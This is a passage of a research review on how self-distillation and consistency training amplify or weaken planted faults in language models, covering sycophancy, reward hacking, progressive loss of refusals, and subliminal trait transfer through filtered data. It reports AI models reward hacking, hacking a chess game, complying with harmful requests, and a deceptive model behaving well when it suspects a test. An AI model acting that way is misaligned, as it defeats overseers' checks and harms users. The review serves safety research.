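For large $k$, $U^{k-1}$ is close to zero except for the highest scores, so a few extreme answers can determine the result. Suppose that 30 percent of answers in the lower half of the scores, 10 percent of those between the 50th and 98th percentiles, and all of those in the top 2 percent are faulty. The fault rate is then 22 percent for a random answer, 19 percent for the best of two and 88 percent for the best of 100. A developer who tested only small values of $k$ would conclude that selection reduces faults.

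Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the curve predicts the direction of change. For factual questions where a user had suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

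### Nearly flat curves

In the experiments with planted faults, Africa and Mani sorted answers into ten groups by score. The share of faulty answers varied little with score, usually differing by less than 10 percentage points between groups. This is plausible for a score such as average log-probability, which measures how typical an answer is of the model, because cheating can be as typical as honest work once a model has learned to cheat.

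Selection has little effect when the curve is flat. With diverse decoding on reward hacking in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the share of faulty answers ranged only from 47 to 56 percent, so selection could not have moved the share among the targets outside that range. Yet reward hacking in the two largest models rose by 23 points on average.

Africa and Mani also varied the number of answers per prompt on Llama 3.1 8B. With one answer, there is nothing to select from, but reward hacking still fell by 15 to 22 points, depending on the method. With 16 answers, it fell by only 7 to 10 points. With two answers, diverse decoding raised it by 9.8 points.

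They infer that the main cause is a shift in the whole distribution of targets. If $P$ is the flawed model's distribution over answers and $Q$ is the distribution of the targets, the size of the shift is $D(Q\,\|\,P)$, averaged over prompts. A method can produce such a shift without comparing answers, for example by asking the model to revise a draft.

This explanation is incomplete. If the targets are unaltered samples from the model, $Q$ equals $P$ and there is no shift. The average training update is then zero as well at the start of training, because

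$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0.$$

The actual targets differed somewhat from $P$, because the methods favored likely tokens when sampling and cut answers off at 256 tokens. But almost any further fine-tuning might weaken a fault a model has just learned from a narrow dataset. The experiments had no control model trained on unrelated text, which would have tested this. Africa and Mani acknowledge that there is still no complete causal account.

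Another experiment suggests that the size of the shift isn't what matters. The researchers replaced some of the targets for a reward-hacking Llama 3.1 8B with answers from other models.

| Source of the new answers | Change with no targets replaced | With a quarter replaced | With half replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 8B model | −19.5 | −27.8 | −39.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | −24.9 | −11.7 | −2.4 |

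The training worked better with answers from the small model, but using the larger, stronger model nearly canceled the training's effect. The researchers suggest that its answers may have been too unlike the student's own. If so, a bigger shift can help less than a smaller one, and the divergence $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ alone doesn't predict the outcome.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The two results with no targets replaced describe the same condition but differ by more than 5 points, which shows roughly how noisy the measurements are. Some of the reductions are larger than the experiment's stated starting rate of 22.78 percent, so either that rate or the unit must be wrong. The paper also calls the small model the instruction-tuned version in one place and the base version in another.

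### A control without selection

Africa and Mani compared the consistency methods with plain self-training, in which the model writes one answer per prompt, always choosing the most likely token, then trains on that answer. Self-training reduced reward hacking in 70 percent of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 80 percent of another 20, about as often as the target-generating methods or more often. For those two faults, most of the consistency methods seem to add little to training on the model's own answers.

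Sycophancy was different, because plain self-training left its average rate almost unchanged while most of the other methods raised it.

| Method | Runs in which sycophancy shrank | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-training | 30% | −0.7 |
| Diverse decoding | 42% | −1.7 |
| Self-confidence | 12% | +4.2 |
| Multi-view consistency | 20% | +4.2 |
| Self-rewarding | 24% | +6.0 |
| Self-refinement | 24% | +7.8 |

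The researchers conclude that selecting and scoring answers drives the increase in sycophancy, but the table only partly supports this. Self-refinement and self-rewarding had the largest increases, though neither chooses between candidate answers in these experiments. Diverse decoding does, and it slightly reduced sycophancy. Refinement might raise sycophancy in another way, if a sycophantic model makes its answers more agreeable when revising them to be better.

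The control also differs from the consistency methods less than the averages suggest. Sycophancy shrank in only 30 percent of the control's runs, compared with 25 percent across the seven methods. When runs were matched by model and seed, only multi-view consistency was significantly worse than plain self-training (by 7.2 points, $p = 0.042$). Most of the other methods sampled their answers with some randomness, which could account for part of the difference.

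Selection did seem to matter in another test, which used an independently trained reward model to choose among the organism's answers. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average increase was just 1.5 points. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that public reward models often score agreement above correction.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model is trained only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model is also trained as an assistant, usually with RLHF. The five target-generating methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both. Africa and Mani conclude that RLHF strongly protects a model against this kind of amplification.

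One pair of models is weak evidence for that conclusion. The average increase over all five smaller models was only about 4 points, so the base version of Llama 3.1 8B accounts for nearly all of it. The three models outside the pair must have averaged an increase of about 0.3 points, and two of them, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, are also base models. Something particular to Llama's base version may explain the result better than the lack of instruction tuning does.

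The claim can be true even though Shapira and colleagues found that a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it. They measured the effect of RLHF itself on sycophancy, while Africa and Mani measured how much consistency training then adds to a planted fault. An instruction-tuned organism that started out close to 100 percent sycophantic would also have had little room to get worse.

### Stable and brittle faults

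Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable faults and weakens brittle ones. Agreeing with the user works in almost any conversation, so a sycophantic model gives much the same answer however it is asked. Reward hacking takes many forms. One model repeated the same question to meet a required count, while others tried to guess the test cases. Consistency training should therefore reinforce a habit that recurs across samples and weaken tricks that vary from one sample to the next.

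The researchers compared the targets that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 70B Instruct produced for the same prompts. The divergence between the two models was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

This measures stability indirectly, because it compares two models with each other rather than one model's answers to different versions of a prompt. The tasks also differ. The sycophancy prompts all ask for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, so even honest answers would vary little, while the reward hacking tasks range from programming to writing. Comparing honest and sycophantic answers to the same math problems would separate the effect of the fault from that of the task.

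The results from the largest models make the theory harder to test. Reward hacking grew in all ten runs at 70 billion parameters, after shrinking in 58 percent of the comparable runs on smaller models. Emergent misalignment shrank in all ten of its runs at the larger size. The researchers suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which would make reward hacking stable. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result. A stronger test would measure stability first and then predict which faults will grow. The ten reward-hacking runs also came from only two model organisms, each trained with five methods and a single seed, so the reversal could depend on how those two turned out.

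### Why earlier experiments reduced sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues had used the same two cue-based methods to make models less sycophantic. Gautam, Shah and colleagues found that output-level training on jailbreaks alone also made Gemma 3 27B less sycophantic.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. The earlier experiments used ordinary assistants that usually answered clean prompts without sycophancy, so training spread that behavior to the prompts with a cue. The organisms were already sycophantic, often even when answering clean prompts.

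But the explanation doesn't fit the paper's example of a clean prompt, in which the user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 without suggesting an answer. The model could still answer wrongly or open with needless praise, but it can't confirm a mistake the user hasn't made. If the clean prompts in the experiment were like this one, something else must explain the increase in sycophancy. The low MMLU scores and the judge's forced choice are both possible explanations.

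The cue for emergent misalignment is the sentence "I'm willing to take significant risks for potentially higher returns", added to a question about money. That sentence should change the advice, so it isn't irrelevant. The researchers had also planted the fault using only prompts that contained this sentence. The model organisms may therefore have given better advice without it, which would explain why both methods nearly eliminated the fault.

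### From planted faults to natural ones

The study shows that consistency training can strengthen or weaken a fault. But a fault that a model picks up from 20 math problems may be easier to change than one that formed over the whole of its training, so the study's percentages are a poor guide to how consistency training would affect sycophancy in a commercial assistant.

The statistical tests also make the results look more certain than they are. By the paper's calculation, a sycophancy result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in ten billion times. That calculation treats the 174 runs as independent, but several methods started from each organism, and all the organisms come from seven models, six of them from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Runs with no change also count as runs in which the fault did not shrink, so the 75 percent reported for sycophancy may include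 some in which it stayed the same.

Language models judged much of the behavior, and their errors could affect the rates. For emergent misalignment, GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores below 30 as misaligned. Moving the cutoff between 20 and 40 made little difference. However, that check covered 75 runs. The fault shrank in at least 96 percent of those runs, compared with 72 percent of all runs, so the check is weak evidence about the others.

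Africa and Mani did not test models that deceive deliberately. They expect deception to be a coherent fault that serves a goal, and by their theory such a fault is likely to grow. A deceptive model might also behave well whenever it suspects a test. Its targets would then look good, and the measured fault rate could fall while the model's goal stayed the same.

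## What happens when the trained model becomes the next teacher

Africa and Mani trained each flawed model on its own answers only once. A developer can repeat the process, using each trained model as the teacher for the next round. This is recursive self-distillation if the teacher sees context that the student does not. On-policy methods in which teacher and student share weights at every step are already recursive, even if the developer thinks of them as a single training run.

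### How a small shift adds up

If the teacher is frozen, training can change the student's behavior only as much as the context changes the teacher's. Suppose a model shows a fault 5 percent of the time, and the context raises the log-odds of the fault by 0.5. The teacher then shows the fault about 8 percent of the time. Once the student matches that rate, further training won't raise it.

If that student becomes the next teacher, the same context pushes the rate up again, this time from 8 percent. With a starting rate $p_0$ and a shift $\delta$ per round, the rate after $n$ rounds satisfies

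$$\ln\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + n\delta.$$

| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen teacher | 5% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Each student teaches the next | 5% | 8% | 13% | 19% | 28% | 39% | 51% |

The second row assumes that the shift stays constant, which real training doesn't guarantee. If each shift were half the size of the one before, the shifts would total at most 1, and the rate would level off at about 13 percent. Repetition can also reduce a fault. A context that lowers the log-odds by 0.5 each round would bring the rate down from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent in six rounds.

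The same reasoning applies to whole answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, treat the change that a context makes to an answer's log-probability as an implicit reward $r(y)$. This is the pointwise mutual information that Nicolicioiu and colleagues used for demonstrations. If this reward stayed the same from round to round, and each student matched its teacher, the model after $n$ rounds would be

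$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,n\,r(y)}.$$

An answer that the context favors only slightly would eventually replace the others. The developer chooses the context but may not know which answers it favors.

### Harmless remarks and a loss of refusals

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) found that repeatedly using the trained model as the next teacher can make a model comply with harmful requests, even if its answers are safe at the start. The paper calls this gradual change progressive misalignment. The experiments used Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, with 20 harmful requests on subjects such as weapons, theft and hacking. Both models initially refused these requests or answered them safely. The teacher's extra context was a short remark that didn't ask for compliance, such as "Excellent" or "I like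 Owls".

Each update used one request. In the off-policy version, the model wrote its answer with the remark in its prompt. In the on-policy version, it wrote its answer without the remark, and the teacher's prompt included the remark as feedback. The updated model then served as both student and teacher for the next request.

On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other harmful requests, off-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance from 31 to 97 percent in Qwen3 and from 26 to 94 percent in Phi-4. On-policy training with the same remark raised it to between 47 and 57 percent. With "I like Owls", on-policy training raised Qwen3's compliance to 73 percent. Scores on StrongREJECT also rose sharply. The original models already complied with more than a quarter of the SORRY-Bench requests, so training amplified an existing fault.

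With the control remark "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same, so whether repeated self-distillation makes a model less safe depends on the context.

Two other controls suggest that the repetition matters. Compliance did not rise when Abdel Sadek and colleagues fine-tuned the original models on their 20 safe answers, or when they distilled those answers from a frozen teacher. But the frozen teacher supplied the same 20 answers each time, while the recursive teacher wrote new ones. A frozen teacher that also wrote new answers would separate the effect of updating the teacher from the effect of new answers.

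The next table shows how often Qwen3 14B complied on SORRY-Bench after other versions of the training.

| Training requests and context | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful, comments from a simulated user (highest rates) | 64% | 55% |
| 10 harmful and 10 harmless, "Excellent" | 84% | 48% |
| 5 harmful and 15 harmless, "Excellent" | 72% | 14% |

Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause misalignment on their own, but the researchers also found harmless prompts that did.

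A smaller model simulated the users, playing either an enthusiastic learner or a practical person. In the on-policy version, it praised each answer, including refusals. In the off-policy version, it stated a preference before the answer, such as for clear explanations. These users are less neutral than a remark about owls. They were instructed to accept refusals and never press for compliance, but also to be positive about every answer, so once the model began to comply, they praised that too. A stated preference for useful explanations might also favor helping over refusing.

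Compliance rose more in larger models. In Qwen3 models trained off-policy with "Excellent", it fell slightly at 0.6 billion parameters and rose by 64 points at 32 billion. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to context, which gives the student more to learn. The trend may level off, since the 14-billion-parameter model gained 66 points in the main experiment and had almost no room to rise further.

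The models' scores on grade-school math and following precise instructions did not fall, so a developer who tested only for lost abilities would have missed the problem. Any ordinary test of refusals would have exposed it.

### A change in the opening words

The trained models differed from the originals mainly in the first few tokens of their answers. This fits earlier findings that safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. A model that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse, so a small change in the probability of that opening can change the whole answer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hypothesize that the remark slightly changes the probabilities of these first tokens and that repetition amplifies the change.

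The constant shift in the illustration can't explain this result. When the researchers put the remarks in the original models' prompts, compliance stayed the same or fell. If the remarks had kept having that effect, training would have left the models equally safe or made them safer. Their effect must have changed as the weights changed, perhaps because the remarks first altered the wording of refusals and only later made refusals less likely. Nobody has yet tested this explanation.

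One possible reason for the stronger off-policy effect is the direction of the KL divergence. The off-policy version used the forward divergence and the on-policy version the reverse. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, isolated this difference by distilling from teachers that left the last item off a list in about 20 percent of their outputs. The students almost never made this mistake, and they wrote the training text in both conditions. If $p$ is the student's error rate, $q$ the teacher's and $\eta$ the learning rate, a simple model gives these speeds for the student's log-odds:

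$$\text{forward: } 2\eta\,(q-p), \qquad \text{reverse: } 2\eta\,p(1-p)\left(\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

Because of the factor $p$, a student trained with the reverse divergence is slow to learn anything it rarely does. For $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0.0007$, the forward divergence's push is about 50 times as strong. In the experiments, 42 training steps raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 points with the forward divergence and by less than 0.05 points with the reverse. But the reverse divergence can delay a fault without preventing it, since some students learned the mistake from it when training lasted five times as long.

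Progressive misalignment also took more passes through the requests on-policy (20 to 50) than off-policy (3 to 6), though the learning rates differed too. On-policy training is not reliably milder, since Phi-4 reached 98 percent compliance in one on-policy run with a higher learning rate, even though half of its training requests were harmless.

### How much the experiment shows

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested each model at many points in training and reported results from the point with the highest combined misalignment score on a set of validation questions. A developer who stopped training at another point might see a much smaller effect. The researchers chose the control remark's results by the same rule, which makes the evidence that the remark is harmless more convincing.

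The compliance rates also exclude models that gave broken answers more than 5 percent of the time. This is sensible because a judge model can mistake gibberish for compliance. But with enough training, the models started to produce nonsense or repeat the feedback, so the high compliance rates hold only for a limited period before the model breaks down.

The study covered two model families and no model above 32 billion parameters. It also repeated the same few requests with nothing else to learn, whereas developers normally use self-distillation to teach something useful. The researchers leave open whether safety would erode the same way if the goal were, say, better programming.

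Other work suggests that repeated self-training might weaken safety. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that refusal rates in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models fell from 96–99 percent to about 70–75 percent during 500 steps of self-training with two methods. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a similar loss of safety in a programming model that trained on problems it had set itself. The data suggested that bad examples were probably not the cause. Both results support the general concern about repeated self-training but not the proposed mechanism, because neither involves a remark like "Excellent".

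### When repetition helps or changes little

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, found no clear loss of refusals after three rounds of self-training on mathematics with Qwen3-8B. Refusals fell by 10 points in a first test with 10 prompts, but a larger test with 50 prompts did not confirm the drop. Three repetitions of the larger test gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change is smaller than about 11 points, so a loss large enough to matter in practice is still possible.

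Their mathematics results show that a stable average can hide lost abilities. On a set of 1,163 problems, a model trained on answers that matched its own majority vote could no longer reliably solve 88 that it had solved before. Repeated tests of an untrained model typically produced only 8 such apparent losses. When the researchers instead trained the model on answers that matched an answer key, it lost 106 problems even though its average accuracy rose by 5.6 points.

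Some repeated self-training improves models. Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn, and it kept each skill while learning the next. The teacher's weights followed the student's, but the teacher's prompt also included an expert's demonstration for each question. The demonstrations gave every update new outside information, which a fixed remark doesn't provide.

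*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) used real users' follow-up messages as the teacher's context. Training on 14,000 conversations modestly improved scores on most benchmarks. For example, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent in a comparison of general answers. The only clear decline was on difficult mathematics and programming prompts, where Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0 to 7.8 percent. But these benchmarks don't measure refusals, so the results don't contradict progressive misalignment.

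Self-training can even reduce misalignment. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model write programs by sampling only from its more likely tokens, then trained it on those programs without checking them. One round raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on a programming benchmark from 42.4 to 55.3 percent.

A small student project at Stanford repeated this procedure for ten rounds on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 10.2 to 5.8 percent. When the students first made the misalignment five times as strong, the same training raised the share from 15.2 to 19.0 percent.

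They attribute the difference to the tokens that sampling leaves out. If misaligned tokens are too unlikely to be sampled, they never appear in the training text, and training makes them rarer still. If they are likely enough to appear, training can reinforce them. Each condition had only one run and 400 answers per test, so chance could account for part of these changes. Even so, the explanation is a good reason for a developer to find out how bad the misalignment is before using this method to repair it.

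### Collapse under repeated self-training

Repeatedly turning the trained model into the next teacher can also destroy its general abilities. In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions with a teacher that saw feedback on the student's answers. They varied how often they copied the student's weights into the teacher.

| Teacher update | Accuracy after 100 steps |
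|---|---|
| Every step | Collapsed by step 10 |
| Every 2 steps | 22.5% |
| Every 50 steps | 75.5% |
| Moving average of the student's weights | 64.5–71.3% |
| Never | 69.7% |

When the teacher was updated at every step, the answers grew to nearly 17,000 tokens within 14 steps. Updating every 50 steps worked best at first, but in a longer run accuracy fell to zero at step 189. Guo and colleagues explain that a scheduled update can copy a student that is temporarily doing badly, and the teacher then reinforces the problem.

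The remedy is to update the teacher only when the student's reward has risen and its answers show no sign of growing out of control. With only three teacher updates, this gave 80.6 percent accuracy after 300 steps. The check might not catch progressive misalignment, since a model can stop refusing requests it once refused while its scores on other tasks hold steady.

Even slow updates to the teacher can strengthen an unwanted habit. Kim and colleagues found that moving the teacher's weights 5 percent of the way toward the student's at each step hurt mathematical reasoning more than freezing the teacher did. They describe a loop in which an overconfident student becomes a teacher that writes even more confidently.

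The damage may not show up as less agreement between a model's answers. In one of Xu and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the accuracy of the model's majority vote on the training problems rose from 77.9 to 85.1 percent, and the vote became more unanimous. Over the same period, the share of test answers cut off at the length limit rose from 47 to 96 percent because the model had begun to repeat itself endlessly.

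Model collapse is the decline of models trained over successive generations on model-written data. Sampling causes part of this decline. An answer that a model gives 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of being absent from 100 samples, in which case a student trained on those samples gets no example of it. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews evidence that rare events disappear in this way and behavior becomes narrower. Progressive misalignment is different because the models still wrote coherent text and the behavior they lost was common.

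According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when training uses only synthetic data. The usual advice is to mix real data into every generation. Adding harmless requests did not reliably prevent progressive misalignment, but the model also wrote the answers to those requests, so the experiment did not test whether answers from outside the model would help.

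## Traits that pass through data that look harmless

Progressive misalignment began with answers that looked safe. In a related effect, subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from text that has nothing to do with that trait. This shows more directly how little reading a training set can reveal about what a model will learn from it.

### Owls in the numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. Their best-known experiment works as follows:

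1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and ask it for its favorite animal.

The student named owls more than 60 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent without this training, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Nature Asia's Japanese press release reports that students of a misaligned teacher also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations. In IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, Cloud describes the same effect with code and worked math solutions, and with examples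 that the team had checked by hand. Using a language model to judge the data did not reveal the trait either, according to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

This can happen without a code hidden in the numbers. Suppose the owl prompt raises the chance that the teacher's next number is even from 50 to 52 percent. Nobody could notice this in a list of ten numbers. But in 10,000 such lists, about 52,000 of the 100,000 numbers would be even instead of 50,000, a difference of more than 12 standard deviations. Fine-tuning adds up these small differences across the whole dataset.

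Any prompt that changes the teacher's answers leaves such a trace. For a question $x$, a prompt $s$ and an answer $y$ sampled under that prompt, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, use the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s, x)}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid s, x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big) \ge 0.$$

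On average, then, the answers are more probable with the prompt than without it, even when they contain only numbers.

### Why it matters that the model is the same

Liu and colleagues also tested transfer between three models. Each teacher wrote 40,000 lists of numbers under an owl prompt, and each student trained on the 10,000 lists that its own probabilities linked most strongly to the prompt. The table shows how often the students preferred owls after this training.

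| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

A short calculation suggests why shared weights help. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student whose weights have changed by a small amount $\Delta_T$, for instance through training to love owls. On any input, its outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\Delta_S \approx \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$ (ignoring a constant factor), so

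$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. With different starting weights, the two models have different matrices $J$, and the guarantee no longer holds. The result covers only one small step and doesn't show whether the student's behavior will change noticeably.

With self-targets, the teacher and student are always versions of the same model, and the teacher usually has a prompt that the student lacks. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) point out that subliminal learning from a prompted teacher is a special case of context distillation in which the questions are unrelated to the prompt.

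In the earlier example, a system prompt reduces insults but makes a model more dismissive of a religious minority. A developer who knew about this bias might delete every target that mentions religion. But the model would still have produced the remaining targets under that prompt, and training on them could pass on the bias. The risk is smaller for counterfactual targets, because the teacher sees only the clean question, with no extra instruction whose side effects could pass to the student.

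Using a different model as the teacher reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Gemma 3 12B answered open-ended questions with a hidden fondness for subjects such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan. The fondness could pass to other models even after aggressive filtering of those answers, which have much more room for subtle hints than a list of numbers does.

### A direction written into the student

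The calculation above doesn't cover a teacher that differs from the student only in its prompt, because their weights are identical and $\Delta_T$ is zero. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They argue that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behavior in some direction. They also argue that training on the teacher's answers writes a similar vector into the student.

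To measure both vectors, let $h(s, x)$ be the activations on input $x$ under system prompt $s$. Then

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\theta_0}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_{\theta_0}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big],$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\theta}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\theta_0}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big].$$

The teacher's vector is what the prompt adds to the original model, and the student's vector is what training adds without the prompt. During training, the student's vector turned steadily toward the teacher's. In students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the cosine similarity stayed near 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

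In the main experiment, training on a cat-loving teacher's numbers raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B named cats from 2.0 to 67.7 percent, averaged over six runs. The same numbers changed the rate by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points in Qwen2.5 models of other sizes. Blank and colleagues then tested whether the vectors cause the preference. They also repeated the tests with a teacher fine-tuned rather than prompted to love cats, whose student named cats only 19.2 percent of the time.

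| Test | Prompted teacher | Fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Write the numbers with $v_{\text{teacher}}$ added to the original model | Student names cats about 20 times as often as the untrained model | About 50% of the preference appears |
| Keep the teacher's trait but remove $v_{\text{teacher}}$ while it writes | Nearly all of the effect disappears | No transfer |
| Add $v_{\text{student}}$ to the untrained model | Preference rises, but not to the student's level | 58% of the preference appears |
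| Undo the change along $v_{\text{student}}$ in the trained student | Over 50% of the preference disappears | Over 80% disappears |

The proposed explanation for the owl result is that a steering vector also shifts unrelated outputs, in ways peculiar to the model. For example, a vector that makes a model talk about cats also changes the numbers it generates. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the shifted numbers. The student can reproduce those numbers by learning the vector, which then makes it talk about cats as well. The vector for cats shifts numbers differently in a different model, so a student built on that model would not learn to talk about cats from this data.

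The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the preferences that a steering vector could produce in Qwen tended to be the ones that transferred through training (correlation 0.75). Neither steering nor training made Qwen prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. But a single vector doesn't reproduce the whole effect, and Blank and colleagues say it isn't a complete explanation.

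### Abilities that no prompt produced

Traits that are too complicated for a prompt are a larger problem for the account. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher on 50,000 examples to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a task that no language model could have seen before. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered ordinary instructions. The researchers filtered out anything with digits or words from the task prompt and trained a student on the rest. In a second experiment, a teacher that had learned to count letters answered unrelated instructions.

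The table compares the students to system prompts and to a steering vector that the researchers optimized directly for each task. For the random network, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| | Random network | Random network, inputs shifted by 0.5 | Letter counting | Counts above the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best system prompt | Larger average error than guessing the average | – | 29.8% | – |
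| Optimized steering vector | 0.39 | 0.11 | 48.8% | 0.0% |
| Student | 0.38 | 0.29 | 59.8% | 11.1% |
| Teacher | 0.92 | – | 95.2% | – |

The untrained model counted letters correctly 27.3 percent of the time, and on the random network it almost never answered in the right format. The steering vector matched the student on familiar inputs to the network but did much worse on slightly different ones, so the students had learned something that a single vector at one layer doesn't capture.

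The random-network skill transferred only when the student trained on the probabilities the teacher gave its 32 most likely tokens. When trained on the text alone, the student learned the answer format but scored 0.00. Letter counting transferred through text alone.

Other experiments in the study transferred behavior that matters more for safety. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its students, trained on numbers, answered in French for 23.5 percent of these prompts and never for prompts with male names. Another teacher was steered to cheat at chess. A student trained on its numbers tried to hack the game in 58.3 percent of episodes, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model.

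These results don't refute the steering-vector account for context distillation, where the teacher differs from the student only in its prompt. The teachers in the random-network and letter-counting experiments had learned their skills through fine-tuning, so their weights contained more than a prompt could supply. The teacher's weights can also differ from the student's in self-imitation, as in Constitutional AI, where only the teacher had been through helpfulness training.

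### What reading the targets can't show

Traits can still pass to the student in on-policy training, where the student writes the text itself. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) had a student continue ordinary documents while a teacher with a preference for bears supplied next-token probabilities. They screened out any text about bears, but the student still acquired the preference. Training repeatedly on a few hundred texts produced about 90 percent as much transfer as training on 20,000.

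Much of the signal was in the probabilities of tokens that did not appear in the text. Bear-related tokens were among the teacher's ten most likely far more often than among the original model's, and the student learned from those rankings. In a version that used only the ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it when teacher and student were the same model. A developer inspecting on-policy training data would have to examine these probabilities as well as the text.

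Reading and filtering the self-targets therefore can't show by itself that the student picked up no other traits. Filters are still worth using because they catch faults that appear in the text, which may well be most of the faults in ordinary prose. But the developer also has to test the student, even when the targets look clean.

### Limiting the transfer and what it costs

One remedy keeps the student close to the original model while it learns. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty to the usual fine-tuning loss:

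$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; t) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tuning}}(\theta) + \lambda(t)\, D\big(\pi_{\theta_0}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

The weight $\lambda(t)$ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. Penalizing drift early worked better than penalizing it late, when the student had already begun to acquire the trait.

The researchers tested this on math solutions written by animal-loving teachers. Averaged over five models, ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.3 points, and the penalty reduced that increase to 0.85. Math accuracy rose by 22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 without it. Some models did worse than average. The penalty reduced Llama-3-8B's math gain by 7.3 points, and Gemma-3-4B's probability of naming the animal still rose by 4.1 points, compared with 13.3 without the penalty.

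In these experiments, the developer wanted the model to learn the math but not the animal trait, and the two were separate. Context distillation is a harder case, because when a developer distills a safety prompt, the intended behavior itself differs from the original model's. A penalty on all drift therefore also hinders the change the developer wants.

Liu and colleagues penalize movement only along a direction they have measured for a particular trait. When Qwen was trained on numbers from a malicious teacher, this penalty cut its malicious answers from 29.5 to 6.4 percent, with no loss of accuracy on the number task. A general drift penalty that worked as well lowered accuracy by about 12 points. In the animal experiments with Llama, though, the targeted penalty lowered accuracy by about 4 points. It also requires the developer to know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark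 arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to find and prevent the transfer without that knowledge.

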